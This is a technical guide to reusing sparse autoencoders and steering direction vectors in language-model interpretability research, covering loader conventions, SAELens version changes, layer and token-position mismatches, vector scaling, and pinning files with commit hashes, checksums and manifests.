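The original SAE adds a vector of length 1.5 along latent 1's direction, while the converted SAE adds one of length 2 along latent 2's direction. L0 is 1 in both cases, so comparing L0 doesn't reveal the change. The reconstruction may get worse, but the change affects a researcher studying one latent more directly, because that latent now responds to different text.

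The correct way to choose latents depends on how the publisher trained the SAE. The SAE library from the research group OpenMOSS has a setting, on by default, that multiplies encoder outputs by decoder norms before the activation function and divides by them again afterwards. In the example, such an SAE selects latent 2 and gives it an activation value of 2, while plain TopK on the same weights would select latent 1. If an SAE was trained this way, a loader can divide the decoder directions by their norms and multiply the encoder by the same norms, and plain TopK then selects the right latents. If the SAE was trained with plain TopK, the loader should leave the norms unchanged or rank the latents by their original values.

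The OpenMOSS setting has no effect on ReLU, since multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a number's sign. With JumpReLU, the setting applies the stored threshold $\theta_i$ to $n_i z_i$, so a loader without the setting must use $\theta_i / n_i$ instead.

TopK implementations can also differ when fewer than $k$ encoder outputs are positive. With outputs of $(3, -1, -2)$ and $k = 2$, a loader that keeps the two largest values gives $(3, -1, 0)$, while one that also applies ReLU gives $(3, 0, 0)$.

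The next table gives the changes for each conversion when the loader makes it correctly. For the decoder norms, it covers ReLU and JumpReLU.

| | Stop subtracting the decoder bias | Move input scale $c$ into the weights | Make decoder norms 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder matrix | Same | × $c$ | Row $i$ × $n_i$ |
| Encoder bias | $b_{enc} - W_{enc}b_{dec}$ | Same | Entry $i$ × $n_i$ |
| JumpReLU thresholds | Same | Same | Entry $i$ × $n_i$ |
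| Decoder matrix | Same | ÷ $c$ | Column $i$ ÷ $n_i$ |
| Decoder bias | Same | ÷ $c$ | Same |
| Activation values | Same | Same | × $n_i$ |

The order of the conversions can change the activation values. Moving the input scale into the weights divides every decoder norm by $c$. If the loader does this first and then sets the norms to 1, the activation values are $n_i/c$ times the original ones. In the opposite order, they are $n_i$ times the original ones. With $c = 0.2$, two loaders could give identical reconstructions but activation values that differ by a factor of five. This would change the strength of a steering experiment that set a latent to a published value.

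### Version 6 of SAELens

SAELens 6.0.0 came out on 14 July 2025, two days after version 5.11.0, according to the *sae-lens* page on piwheels, a site that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi. By 18 July the newest version was 6.3.0. An installation script that didn't specify a version would have installed version 5 on 13 July and version 6 on 15 July.

According to the SAELens migration guide, the loading function used to return the SAE, its configuration, and a record of how often each latent was active. In version 6, it returns only the SAE. Code that unpacks three values should still run, with a warning, and a separate function returns all three.

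The older call is still in use. The example code on the card of *olmo 3 7b think saes*, a set of SAEs on Hugging Face for a model released after version 6, expects three values. This causes little trouble as long as the older call works.

Version 6 also gave each architecture its own class and settings. The old training settings kept the $k$ of a TopK SAE among the general options for the activation function, while version 6 has a separate field for it. To translate older TopK files, a loader has to find the right $k$ and apply the selection rule from training. As the two-latent example shows, an SAE that uses the wrong rule can still have the right L0. For a TopK SAE from before version 6, a useful check is to run the same activations through the old and new versions and compare which latents each selects.

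The changes to training defaults don't affect existing SAEs, but they matter to a researcher who retrains one with an old script. The table compares the version 6 settings with earlier ones. The earlier values for JumpReLU are from the migration guide, and the rest are from the 2024 source code.

| Training setting | Earlier default | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU bandwidth | 0.001 | 0.05 |
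| JumpReLU starting threshold | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Initial decoder bias | Geometric median of the activations | Always zero |
| Decoder norms fixed at 1 | Yes | Option removed |
| Sparsity penalty multiplied by decoder norm | No | Always, for the L1 penalty |

The bandwidth is the width of the region around a threshold in which an activation can influence that threshold during training. SAELens increased it fifty-fold so that JumpReLU SAEs would respond more readily during training.

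The last two rows are related. An L1 penalty grows with the activation values, so training can reduce the penalty by shrinking those values and lengthening the decoder directions, without making the SAE sparser. Fixing the decoder norms at 1 prevents this. Multiplying each activation value by its decoder norm in the penalty also prevents it, but lets the norms vary. Converting the decoder norms therefore doesn't change an SAE trained with the 2024 defaults, whose norms are all 1, but it can change every activation value of an SAE trained with version 6. A script that skips the conversion and works on older SAEs may give activation values in different units on newer ones.

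Even the architecture can change when the software saves the SAE. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each token, so a token's latents depend on the other tokens in the batch. Because this is inconvenient in later use, SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* explains, the package saves these SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs, with fixed thresholds. A user who expects BatchTopK but finds JumpReLU in the configuration probably has the right file. L0 can differ from the $k$ used in training, particularly on text unlike the training data, because the thresholds no longer adapt to the batch.

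### The software that runs the subject model

An SAE that loads correctly still needs the kind of activations it was trained on, and these depend on the library that runs the subject model. Hugging Face's Transformers library is the usual choice for running language models. TransformerLens, built for interpretability research, gives models a common layout with named hook points, and SAELens works closely with it.

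TransformerLens can rewrite a model's weights into a form that is easier to analyse but makes the same predictions. One such change is centring. In models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, every component that reads the residual stream first applies LayerNorm, a normalisation step that subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates. The mean therefore has no effect on the predictions, and TransformerLens can change the weights so that nothing adds to it. The residual stream then contains

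$$x' = x - \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j\Big)\,(1, 1, \dots, 1)$$

The predictions are the same, but an SAE trained on $x$ now receives $x'$. In the toy example, centring turns the activation $(10, 1)$ into $(4.5, -4.5)$. Over the four tokens, L0 rises from 0.5 to 1 and variance explained falls from 0.80 to −9.9. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and their mean is usually a much smaller part of the vector, so the effect should be smaller.

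SAELens's training guide says turning centring off is often best, but users of a released SAE should match the publisher's setting. If the publisher trained on centred activations, a user with an uncentred model can subtract the mean from each activation. If the publisher trained on uncentred activations, a user with a centred model has to reload it without centring, because the mean can't be recovered from centred activations. This choice shouldn't come up for Llama and Gemma models, since their normalisation doesn't subtract a mean and centring would change their predictions.

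TransformerLens can also fold the normalisation's learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ into the next layer's weights. If $u$ is the normalised vector before scaling, and the next layer has weights $W$ and bias $b$, then

$$W(\gamma \odot u + \beta) + b = (W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma))\,u + (W\beta + b)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Residual-stream SAEs are unaffected by this. An SAE trained on the normalised vector just before the next layer is affected, because with folding it receives $u$ instead of $\gamma \odot u + \beta$.

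The libraries also name sites differently. In GPT-2, the residual stream after block 1 is `blocks.1.hook_resid_post` in TransformerLens and the output of `transformer.h.1` in Transformers, according to an October 2025 copy of SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*. Users of Transformers often avoid hook names by requesting the model's hidden states, a list of activations for the whole network. That list usually begins with the embedding, the vector for each token before any block has processed it. The output of layer n is then at index n + 1, so layer 0's output is at index 1.

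The card for the Olmo 3 SAEs states that the SAE for layer $L$ uses hidden state $L + 1$. The README of one SAE training library on GitHub instead pairs SAEs with hidden states in order, which is right only if both lists begin at the same point in the model. If the hidden states begin with the embedding and the SAEs with layer 0, every SAE receives activations from one layer too early. The software gives no error, because all residual-stream activations in a model have the same width. The last hidden state needs a separate check, because many models apply a final normalisation to it.

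Start tokens are another source of mismatches. Many models are designed for text that begins with a special token, whose activation is often unusually large. The tokenizer, TransformerLens and a chat template can each add this token automatically, so a text may end up with two start tokens or none. If there is none, the first ordinary word takes that position and may get an unusual activation.

The 2024 code of SAELens added a start token by default and saved this setting with the SAE, with advice to match whatever the model was trained with. For data prepared in advance, the training guide's sample settings put a start token at the beginning of each batch sequence and an end token between documents. A user who tests an SAE trained this way on separate sentences, each with its own start token, gives it somewhat different input from what it was trained on. Printing the token IDs of one short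 text takes seconds and shows which special tokens are present.

When results change after an upgrade, a saved batch of activations can help locate the cause. If the old and new versions of SAELens compute different latents from the same saved activations, the cause is in the SAE or its loader. If the latents match, the researcher can run the same token IDs through the subject model again and compare the new activations with the saved ones. If the activations differ, the cause is probably in the model's weights or the library that runs the model. If they are identical, the cause is probably in the tokenizer or the evaluation code.

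## Why direction vectors are hard to reuse

A direction vector is only a list of a few thousand numbers, so it needs much less software than an SAE, but it is harder to check. The wrong activations usually make an SAE's reconstruction worse, but a direction vector has no reconstruction to check. A user can compute its dot product with any activation of the right width, and the model still produces text if the user adds the vector in the wrong place.

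A user therefore needs several facts that the numbers in the file don't reveal. The table gives the effect of getting each one wrong.

| Fact | Effect of an error | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Exact subject model | The vector may fit the model's activations poorly | An error message if the widths differ, otherwise a weak or odd effect |
| Layer, and whether the count starts at 0 or 1 | A slightly wrong direction and shifted projections | Usually nothing |
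| Token positions | A recomputed vector differs, and projections don't compare with published ones | Usually nothing |
| Chat template and system prompt | As for token positions, and the unsteered model also behaves differently | Usually nothing |
| Sign | Steering and measurements go the wrong way | The opposite effect, though a few prompts may not show it |
| Length of the vector | Steering is too weak or too strong by a constant factor | Little effect if too weak, broken text if too strong |
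| Steering strength | As for length | As for length |

A change in the subject model is easiest to catch before any steering. The steering experiment in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes a run at zero strength. The experiment uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so this run should reproduce the original responses. If it doesn't, the weights or the serving software may have changed.

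### Length and steering strength

Steering replaces an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. The same coefficient $\alpha$ can change the activation by very different amounts because publishers scale $v$ differently. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, $v$ has length 1. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), it keeps the length of the raw difference between means. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) takes a unit direction from a classifier and multiplies it by the gap between the two class means along that direction. Lu and colleagues scaled their steering vectors relative to the average norm of the activations at the layer.

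Suppose the raw difference has norm 20, the activations have an average norm of 100, and the gap along the classifier's direction is 12. The table shows how far a coefficient of 2 moves the activation under each convention.

| Convention | Example | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Unit vector | *From Behavior to Mechanism* | 2 |
| Unit vector × gap between class means | *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | 24 |
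| Raw difference of means | *Steering Awareness* | 40 |
| Unit vector × average activation norm | Lu and colleagues | 200 |

If a raw vector has a norm of 20, a user who applies its coefficient to the unit vector steers at a twentieth of the intended strength. The output hardly changes, so the user may conclude that the vector doesn't work. Applying a coefficient meant for the unit vector to the raw vector is easier to notice, because adding a vector several times larger than the activation will probably ruin the text.

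If the publisher doesn't give a steering strength, the user can't work it out from the length of the vector and has to try a range of values. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and the quality of steering.

Length also matters for methods that don't use a coefficient. Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping, which intervenes only if the projection of an activation onto the Assistant Axis falls below a minimum $\tau$:

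$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The formula works only for a unit vector, and a difference of means generally has some other length, so the user must normalise it first. Suppose $v$ has length 1, the projection is 3 and $\tau$ is 5. The formula adds $2v$, which raises the projection to 5 as intended. If $v$ is instead the raw vector, with norm 20, the dot product is 60, which is already above 5, so the formula does nothing. If the user also multiplies $\tau$ by 20, the formula adds $40v$, which has length 800, and the projection along the axis rises from 3 to 803.

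### An error of one layer

Neighbouring layers have similar residual streams, because each layer adds to what is already there, so a vector from the wrong layer can work fairly well. Suppose the right direction at layer 21 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the one at layer 20. If a user adds the layer 20 vector at layer 21 with a length of 40, its component along the right direction is 36, a 10% loss that few users would notice. The remaining component, of length 17, is perpendicular to the right direction.

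Measurements are more sensitive to the choice of layer. Suppose that at layer 20 ordinary responses have a projection of 6 and role-play responses have 2, so the publisher recommends flagging any response below a threshold of 4. If every projection is 3 higher at layer 21, the values there are 9 and 5, and a monitor reading from that layer will flag nothing. The gap between the groups is still 4, so a plot of the projections would look normal.

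Vectors from layers much farther apart can also be similar. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors for several cues that can influence a model's answer. In Gemma 3 12B, vectors for three different cues had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82, although they came from layers between 12 and 41. But one vector from layer 3 aligned with none of the vectors for the same cue from other datasets. A user who recomputes a vector should compare it with the published one at neighbouring layers too. If the similarity peaks one layer away from the stated layer, the user and the publisher are probably numbering layers differently.

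### Token positions, templates and system prompts

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of text and token positions matters. They built vectors for three chat models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters and kept the steering method the same. The targets included ordinary concepts, such as coffee, and styles, such as heavy emoji use. A judge model counted an output as a success if it showed the target and was still readable.

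| Text used to build the vector | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and an answer showing it | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Averaging helps when the text contains both a prompt and an answer, but hurts when the text is only a prompt. A user who knows the prompts but guesses the positions can therefore lose much of the effect. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the best activations coming from just before the model produces the behaviour. Their scores are the best over a grid of layers and strengths, so they are optimistic for anyone who has to choose these settings in advance, but the comparison between rows and columns is fair.

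Code often identifies a position by counting tokens, which is risky. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), extraction at fixed positions frequently captured padding or the end-of-sequence token. The researchers solved this by searching each model's input for the closing parenthesis token of the chosen answer.

Chat templates make counting harder still. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that the number of template tokens differs between models, which can change the best position for extraction. Editing a single model's template can have the same effect. If a script reads the third token from the end of the prompt and the model's owner adds two tokens to the end of the template, the script will then read what used to be the last token. It will run without an error because the prompt still has a third token from the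 end.

A vector averaged over response tokens is safer when the template changes, since the template can't move those positions relative to the response. But the response tokens still attend to the template, so their activations can change. Whichever tokens a vector uses, the published file stays the same, while the activations a user compares with it and the vector a user gets by recomputing can both change. It isn't clear how large these effects are in practice, but vectors that use one template token are probably the most exposed.

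A direction vector can also depend on the system prompt. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* re-extracted vectors for traits such as assertiveness after prompting the model to adopt different personas. The vectors for the same trait differed, and so did the results of steering and measuring with them. "No system prompt" can be ambiguous because some chat templates insert a default when the user omits one. A publisher can avoid this ambiguity by saving the token IDs of one example prompt with the vector.

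### Two public releases

The Assistant Axis is a well-documented release. Its method is similar to the one Chen and colleagues used in 2025 for persona vectors, which represent character traits. *Gemma Emotion Vectors* is a smaller community release on Hugging Face, with vectors for 171 emotions. The table compares Lu and colleagues' paper on the Assistant Axis with the card of *Gemma Emotion Vectors*.

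| | Assistant Axis | Gemma Emotion Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | Chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B | Base version of Gemma 2 27B |
| Site | Residual stream after the MLP | Residual stream after each block |
| Main layer | The middle one | Layer 31 of 46 |
| Token positions | All response tokens | All tokens from the 50th on |
| Text | Answers to 240 questions, with five system prompts for each role | 205,200 stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
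| Sign | Default persona minus the mean of the roles | Emotion minus the mean of all emotions |
| Steering strength | Relative to the average activation norm | Not given |

Lu and colleagues define "default" as an average over five settings, asking each question with four neutral system prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", and once with no system prompt. They report that capping works best at layers 46 to 53 out of 64 for Qwen and 56 to 71 out of 80 for Llama. Both ranges are possible whether layers are counted from 0 or 1, so a user should check the numbering in the code.

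The code for Lu's *Assistant Axis* (2026) is on GitHub, and Yoo and colleagues' study of other languages showed that the published axis is available for comparison. The paper's demo on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the internals of language models, links to the paper, the code and a vector. Visitors can chat with ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and a capped version side by side. This is a good way to see what capping should do, but a match in a few chats wouldn't show that a user has the right vector. Since the January 2026 release, the paper has also appeared on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Its appearance there gives no information about the vector files, for which a user needs the repository's history.

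The card for *Gemma Emotion Vectors* is unusually precise about software. It lists TransformerLens version 3.3.0, the setting that leaves the weights unmodified, and bfloat16 precision. Its example code selects layer 31 with index 31 in an array of 46 layers. Python counts from zero, so this is the 32nd block.

The file contains two sets of vectors. The publisher made the main set by removing the directions that explain at least half of the variance in 500 neutral dialogues. The raw set has the same shape, so a user who picks the wrong one won't get an error. Each vector also depends on the whole list of emotions, because the publisher subtracted the mean over all 171. Someone who recomputed only "afraid" and a few others would subtract a different mean and get a different vector.

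The repository includes the vectors but not the stories. It only has instructions for generating new stories, so recomputing the vectors in full would be closer to a replication. The card still has placeholders for the paper's title and citation, and a notice that the licensing notes may change. Edits are likely, yet the example code downloads the file without specifying a commit hash. It also switches off PyTorch's protection against files that run code when opened.

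Many vectors have much less documentation alongside them. Neuronpedia lists a set for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B as "20-axbench-reft-r1-res-16k". The name suggests layer 20, a method called ReFT-r1 and the residual stream, but it doesn't include a sign, length or strength. The set comes from AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, whose GitHub repository has a file with the detailed commands and settings for the experiments. A user who knows to look there can probably find the missing facts.

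### Recomputing the vector

The strongest check is to rebuild the vector from the released prompts and compare it with the published one. If the publisher also released the model's responses, the cosine similarity should be almost exactly 1. If the user has to generate new responses or draw new prompts, some difference is normal, and the user has to judge whether it is too large.

A simple approximation helps here. Let $n$ be the number of prompt pairs, and let $R$ be the typical length of one pair's activation difference divided by the length of the averaged vector. Each vector is then a shared direction plus noise, and averaging over $n$ pairs reduces the variance of the noise by a factor of $n$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the noise in two independent vectors is nearly at right angles, so

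$$\cos(v_1, v_2) \approx \frac{1}{1 + (R^2 - 1)/n}$$

Braun measured this ratio for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. It was around 2 for the easiest behaviours to steer and above 4 for the hardest. With 100 pairs, the formula gives a similarity of 0.97 for a ratio of 2 and 0.87 for a ratio of 4. A similarity of 0.90 would therefore be suspicious for a behaviour with a ratio of 2 but unremarkable for one with a ratio of 4.

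Braun also measured the similarity directly by comparing vectors from small random subsets with one from all 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the similarity reached 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly inflated because each subset was part of the 500. When the prompts contained an instruction and the model hadn't yet answered, 10 pairs were enough for a similarity above 0.95 on most behaviours. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found average similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 for two behaviours when it redrew the examples, though it built its vectors from SAE latents.

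Measuring the chance variation for the vector in question is better than reusing one of these numbers. The user can draw several sets of prompts of the size the publisher used, compute a vector from each, and check whether the published vector is as similar to these vectors as they are to each other. Each draw should select whole questions or roles, because multiple responses to the same question aren't independent, and treating them as independent makes the expected similarity too high.

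A low similarity between two vectors can come from a difference in method rather than an error. Lu and colleagues compared the Assistant Axis with the main direction of variation among their role vectors, which is another reasonable way to find the axis. The similarity was above 0.71 at each model's middle layer but only above 0.60 across all layers.

A high cosine similarity isn't enough either. It ignores length, so it is 1 for the unit vector and the raw vector above, whose lengths differ by a factor of 20. It also can't detect a mistake that both computations share, such as reading a padding token. And a similarity of 0.95 allows a larger difference than it seems to, because each vector still has a component at right angles to the other that is 31% of its own length.

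Vectors made by averaging activations can also look alike mostly because their prompts share a question format. Ye and colleagues compared activations from prompts that led up to a target, such as a mention of dogs, with activations from a neutral prompt containing only the same final question and half-finished answer. For Qwen, the similarity was 0.82, although the neutral prompt gave the model no reason to mention the target. Subtracting the neutral prompt's activations removed much of this overlap. For Gemma, when the vectors were simple averages, it also raised steering success from 0.601 with ordinary contrasting prompts to 0.863.

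The user should therefore also compare what the vectors do to the model's outputs. The two vectors need the same length for this comparison, and *Steering Awareness* rescaled vectors from different methods for the same reason. A run without steering and one with a random vector of the same length show how much of the change is due to the direction. The comparison should cover the change on each prompt as well as the average. In Braun's comparison of prompt types, the vectors often worked on different samples, and their effects were negatively correlated for some pairs of prompt types.

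Matching outputs don't prove that two vectors are the same, though. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors can have the same effect. For small pushes, the change in the model's output scores is roughly $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the activation. If $J v_0 = 0$, adding $v_0$ to $v$ leaves this change the same. Such a nonzero $v_0$ exists only if the rank of $J$ is below the width of the activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on earlier work to support this condition, and in practice many directions may have a small effect rather than none.

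They also built vectors for five traits in two models by two methods, the difference of means and the main direction of variation. The cosine similarities between the two methods' vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the average trait scores of the outputs differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since two vectors that point in partly opposite directions may give similar scores because neither has much effect. In another test, they added random vectors of length 1 to the original, unnormalised vector. If the original had a norm of 20, its cosine similarity with the altered version would be about 0.999, so similar outputs would be expected. Still, outputs can show that a vector works without showing that it is the published one.

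### How much steering varies across prompts and models

Even the right vector with the right settings can fail on many prompts. Braun measured how steering changed the model's preference for the answer that showed the behaviour. The preference moved in the wrong direction on 29% to 43% of test samples, depending on the prompt type used to build the vector. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

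This makes a wrong sign easy to miss. If a third of prompts move the wrong way, at least two of three randomly chosen prompts will do so about 26% of the time, and a user who tests only three could reverse a sign that was right. With 101 prompts, this would almost never happen.

Some of this unreliability is predictable. Braun found that steering worked better when the activation differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were clearly separated along the vector. A user can check both without generating any text, but only if the publisher released the prompts. If the differences for a behaviour point in conflicting directions, failing to reproduce the steering effect on a handful of examples is weak evidence that the file is wrong. These results come from one fairly old model and questions with two possible answers, so the exact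 percentages may not hold for newer models or longer responses.

The best way to compute a vector also varies between models. In Ye and colleagues' tests, vectors from the last token of a prompt succeeded 59% of the time for Gemma, 51% for Qwen and 34% for Llama. Averaging over a prompt and its answer raised the rate slightly for Qwen, to 53%, but lowered it to 23% for Llama. Lu and colleagues found that steering away from the Assistant changed their three models in different ways. Qwen was the most likely to describe itself as human, with details such as a birthplace, while Gemma tended to take on nonhuman characters. A user who recomputes the axis for a fourth model shouldn't expect that model to respond much like any of these three, and will need to find new steering layers and strengths.

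## Establishing the exact version and comparing the card with the files

Before running a downloaded SAE or direction vector, a user should identify exactly which files they have and whether the model card describes them correctly. Identifying the files takes a few minutes and leaves a record that others can check. Verifying the card takes longer because cards contain mistakes that no software checks for.

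### From a name to a commit hash

Hugging Face's Python library has a setting called `revision`, which lets the user ask for a particular branch, tag or commit hash instead of the newest commit, as Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains. Only the hash always refers to the same files, so the user should look up the hash that the name currently stands for and then download at that hash:

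```python
from huggingface_hub import HfApi, hf_hub_download

repo = "google/gemma-scope-2b-pt-res"
commit = HfApi().model_info(repo).sha
path = hf_hub_download(repo, FILENAME, revision=commit)
```

Here `FILENAME` is the file's path within the repository. Looking up the hash once also keeps a script from mixing versions. If the script downloads several files by repository name and the owner uploads a change between downloads, it can get weights from one commit and a configuration file from another. The user should download the card, `README.md`, at the same hash, because the repository's web page shows the newest card.

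People can often recover the commit hash of a file they have already downloaded. The library keeps each download in a folder named after the commit, so the path in Hugging Face's example contains `snapshots/894a9adde21d9a3e3843e6d5aeaaf01875c7fade`. This also works for loaders such as SAELens, whose documented examples don't specify a hash, if the loader uses the library's usual cache.

A tag doesn't permanently identify a version, because the repository owner can reassign it. The release notes in *pypi huggingface-hub 0.11.0* give one-line commands for creating a tag and for deleting one "created by mistake". If an owner deletes `v1.0` and creates a new `v1.0` on a later commit, every script that loads `v1.0` still runs, but with different files. Tags are useful for finding the release that a publisher recommends, but the user should then record the full 40-character commit hash that the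 tag points to.

The subject model, the SAE and the evaluation dataset usually sit in separate repositories, and each needs its own hash. The tokenizer and chat template are normally in the subject model's repository, so the model's hash covers them too.

### Checksums

A checksum is a short value computed from a file's bytes. The usual type, SHA-256, is 64 characters long, and changing a single byte of the file gives a completely different value. On Linux, the command `sha256sum` followed by the file name prints the checksum.

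In principle, the commit hash fixes the contents of every file, but a checksum also lets the user check that the copy on their disk is intact. A checksum identifies one file rather than a whole repository. When an owner edits the card, the repository gets a new commit hash, but the checksum of the weights stays the same, so the user can tell that the weights haven't changed. The checksum also still works if the file moves to another site.

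Hugging Face's *Storage limits* shows that, for each large file, the repository's history contains only a small text file, called a pointer, with that file's SHA-256 checksum and size. A user can compare this checksum with one computed from the local copy. A command proposed by hanouticelina (2025) automates the comparison for every file in the cache and lists files missing from either the cache or the repository. A match shows that the local copy is the file the site now holds at that commit. To check that it is also the file somebody used last year, or that nobody has tampered with both the site's copy and its pointer, the user needs a checksum that they recorded earlier and kept elsewhere.

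Comparing file sizes is not enough to detect a change. In Hugging Face's example, a commit from April 2024 changed the checksum of a weights file, but the size stayed at 440,449,768 bytes. The commit's message was "Update LayerNorm tensor names to weight and bias", which suggests that the owner renamed some arrays without changing the numbers. So a new checksum means that the file has changed, but the computation may be the same. Converting weights from the PyTorch format to safetensors also changes the file without necessarily changing the computation. To check whether the numbers differ, the user has to load both files and compare the arrays.

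Checksums can also identify the exact version of an unlabelled file, such as weights on an old server. In a full copy of the repository, `git log --all -p -S` followed by the checksum lists the commits that added or removed the file. This fails if the owner has rewritten the history.

These uses all assume that the publisher uploaded the right files. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a preprint about how the internal representations of the Pythia models develop during training, describes a case where this was false. EleutherAI released Pythia checkpoints from many training steps. Training changes the weights, so the researchers required every checkpoint of a model to have a different checksum. Pythia 2.8B failed this test because files labelled with different steps had identical contents. According to the preprint, a later report on EleutherAI's GitHub page found the same problem between steps 0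 and 6,300. The files loaded normally and had plausible sizes, and a commit hash would not have helped because it would have pointed to the same wrong files. The researchers switched to an intact version before taking the measurements they report.

The preprint also describes the faulty files as copies from the same training steps of another model, the one EleutherAI trained on deduplicated data. The researchers' test would miss such copying because each step would still have its own checksum. To detect it, a user would have to compare the two models' checksums. A checksum can reveal a publisher's mistake only if the user knows of another file whose checksum it should match or differ from.

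### Writing a manifest

A manifest is a file, kept with the experiment, that records the exact version of everything the experiment used. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) has a checklist of what a reader would need to reconstruct its results. For each model, the checklist requires fixed revisions of the model and tokenizer, a hash of the configuration, the number format and the framework version. For each dataset, it requires the revision and a checksum of the list of examples, because two researchers can draw different samples from the same dataset.

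*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of editing groups of SAE latents in Gemma and Llama models. The commit hashes, package versions and numerical settings below come from its experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. Words in capitals are placeholders for the user to fill in.

```yaml
subject_model:
  repository: meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B
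  commit: d04e592bb4f6aa9cfee91e2e20afa771667e1d4b
  weights_sha256: ONE_CHECKSUM_PER_FILE
  tokenizer: same commit
  chat_template: none (base model)
  example_token_ids: TOKEN_IDS_OF_ONE_SHORT_TEXT
  precision: float16, with a float32 output head
artifact:
  repository: OpenMOSS-Team/Llama3_1-8B-Base-LXR-32x
  commit: 336730e758fed3cb2273276703d836aa8659d293
  file: PATH_OF_THE_SAE_FILE
  sha256: CHECKSUM
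  latents: 131072
  hook_point: residual stream after block 15, counting from 0
evaluation_text:
  source: DATASET_AND_COMMIT
  examples_sha256: CHECKSUM_OF_THE_LIST
software:
  torch: 2.9.1
  transformers: 4.57.6
  safetensors: 0.8.0
  loader: NAME_AND_VERSION
  experiment_code: COMMIT
downloaded: DATE
```

The entries cover the seven things that an SAE's scores depend on. They include the token IDs as well as the tokenizer's commit because the IDs show whether the script added a start token, which the commit doesn't determine.

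A manifest is more useful if the software enforces it. In *ASCENT* (2026), a study of how language models handle long texts, every script recomputes the checksums of the weight files before loading them and stops if one doesn't match. The paper's list of models gives the first twelve characters of each commit hash and, for most models, the number of weight files and their total size. Qwen3-8B, for instance, has five files totalling 16,381,516,776 bytes. For three Pythia models, the configuration has only the commit hash, and the checksums are in the results records. A later reader can still check which files the researchers used, but the script would have had no stored checksum to compare them with before loading.

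### When a recorded hash stops working

A commit hash identifies files but doesn't guarantee that they will stay available, because the repository's owner can delete the repository, restrict access to it or rewrite its history.

| Owner's action | Effect on a recorded commit hash | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads a new commit | None, the hash still gives the old files | Everything |
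| Makes the repository private or requires approval | The download fails without permission | Use a local copy, or request access |
| Deletes one large file from storage | The commit remains, but fetching the file fails | Use a local copy |
| Squashes the history into one commit | The old hash no longer works | Compare checksums with the remaining files |
| Deletes the repository | The download fails | Use a local or archived copy |

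Hugging Face suggests squashing to owners who need to free up storage from old versions of large files, or whose repository has become slow after thousands of commits. It warns that squashing can't be undone and that the old versions of large files disappear. Squashing frees the most storage for owners who uploaded several versions of the weights, and a user is most likely to need an old commit from those repositories.

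Squashing a repository's history gives the remaining files a new commit hash, so a user who recorded only the old hash can't tell whether the weights are the same. Recording a checksum of the weights as well lets the user check this by comparing it with the checksum of the current file.

Deleting a single large file leaves its pointer in the history. Hugging Face notes that fetching an old branch or tag will then fail, and suggests a Git setting that skips the error. With that setting, the file saved under the weights file's name can be just the pointer, which is a few lines of text. A loader will almost certainly reject it, but a script that only checks whether the file exists will accept it.

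The simplest protection is a local copy, which keeps working whatever the owner does to the original. Other people can also use a copy in a public archive, and the archive can give it a DOI, the kind of permanent identifier journals use for articles.

Hugging Face offers DOIs for models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing DOI*, owners must ask the company's support staff to delete a repository that has a DOI. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* adds that the DOI also locks renaming and visibility changes, and that the owner can generate a new DOI when the files change. The lock may not prevent the owner from squashing the commit history, so a user should still record the commit hash and checksums. DataCite, which registers these DOIs, states in *DOI Persistence* that nobody can delete them. The files, however, remain available only as long as somebody hosts them.

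Some archives give each version of an upload its own DOI and add another for all versions together, as explained in University of Münster's *DOI versioning*. The shared DOI is convenient for citing a project, but like a branch, it doesn't identify one set of files, so a manifest should contain the DOI of the specific version.

An archived copy on a separate site also protects against problems at Hugging Face. Few SAE publishers are likely to archive terabytes of weights this way, but a single SAE or direction vector is often small enough for the researcher who used it to archive, if the licence permits.

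### Version records in papers from 2026

Papers differ in how much of this information they record and how much of it readers can use. Zhang and colleagues give the full commit hash of every model and SAE in their main experiments, and their supplement adds file names and SHA-256 checksums. A reader with access can obtain exactly the same files as long as the repositories keep those commits.

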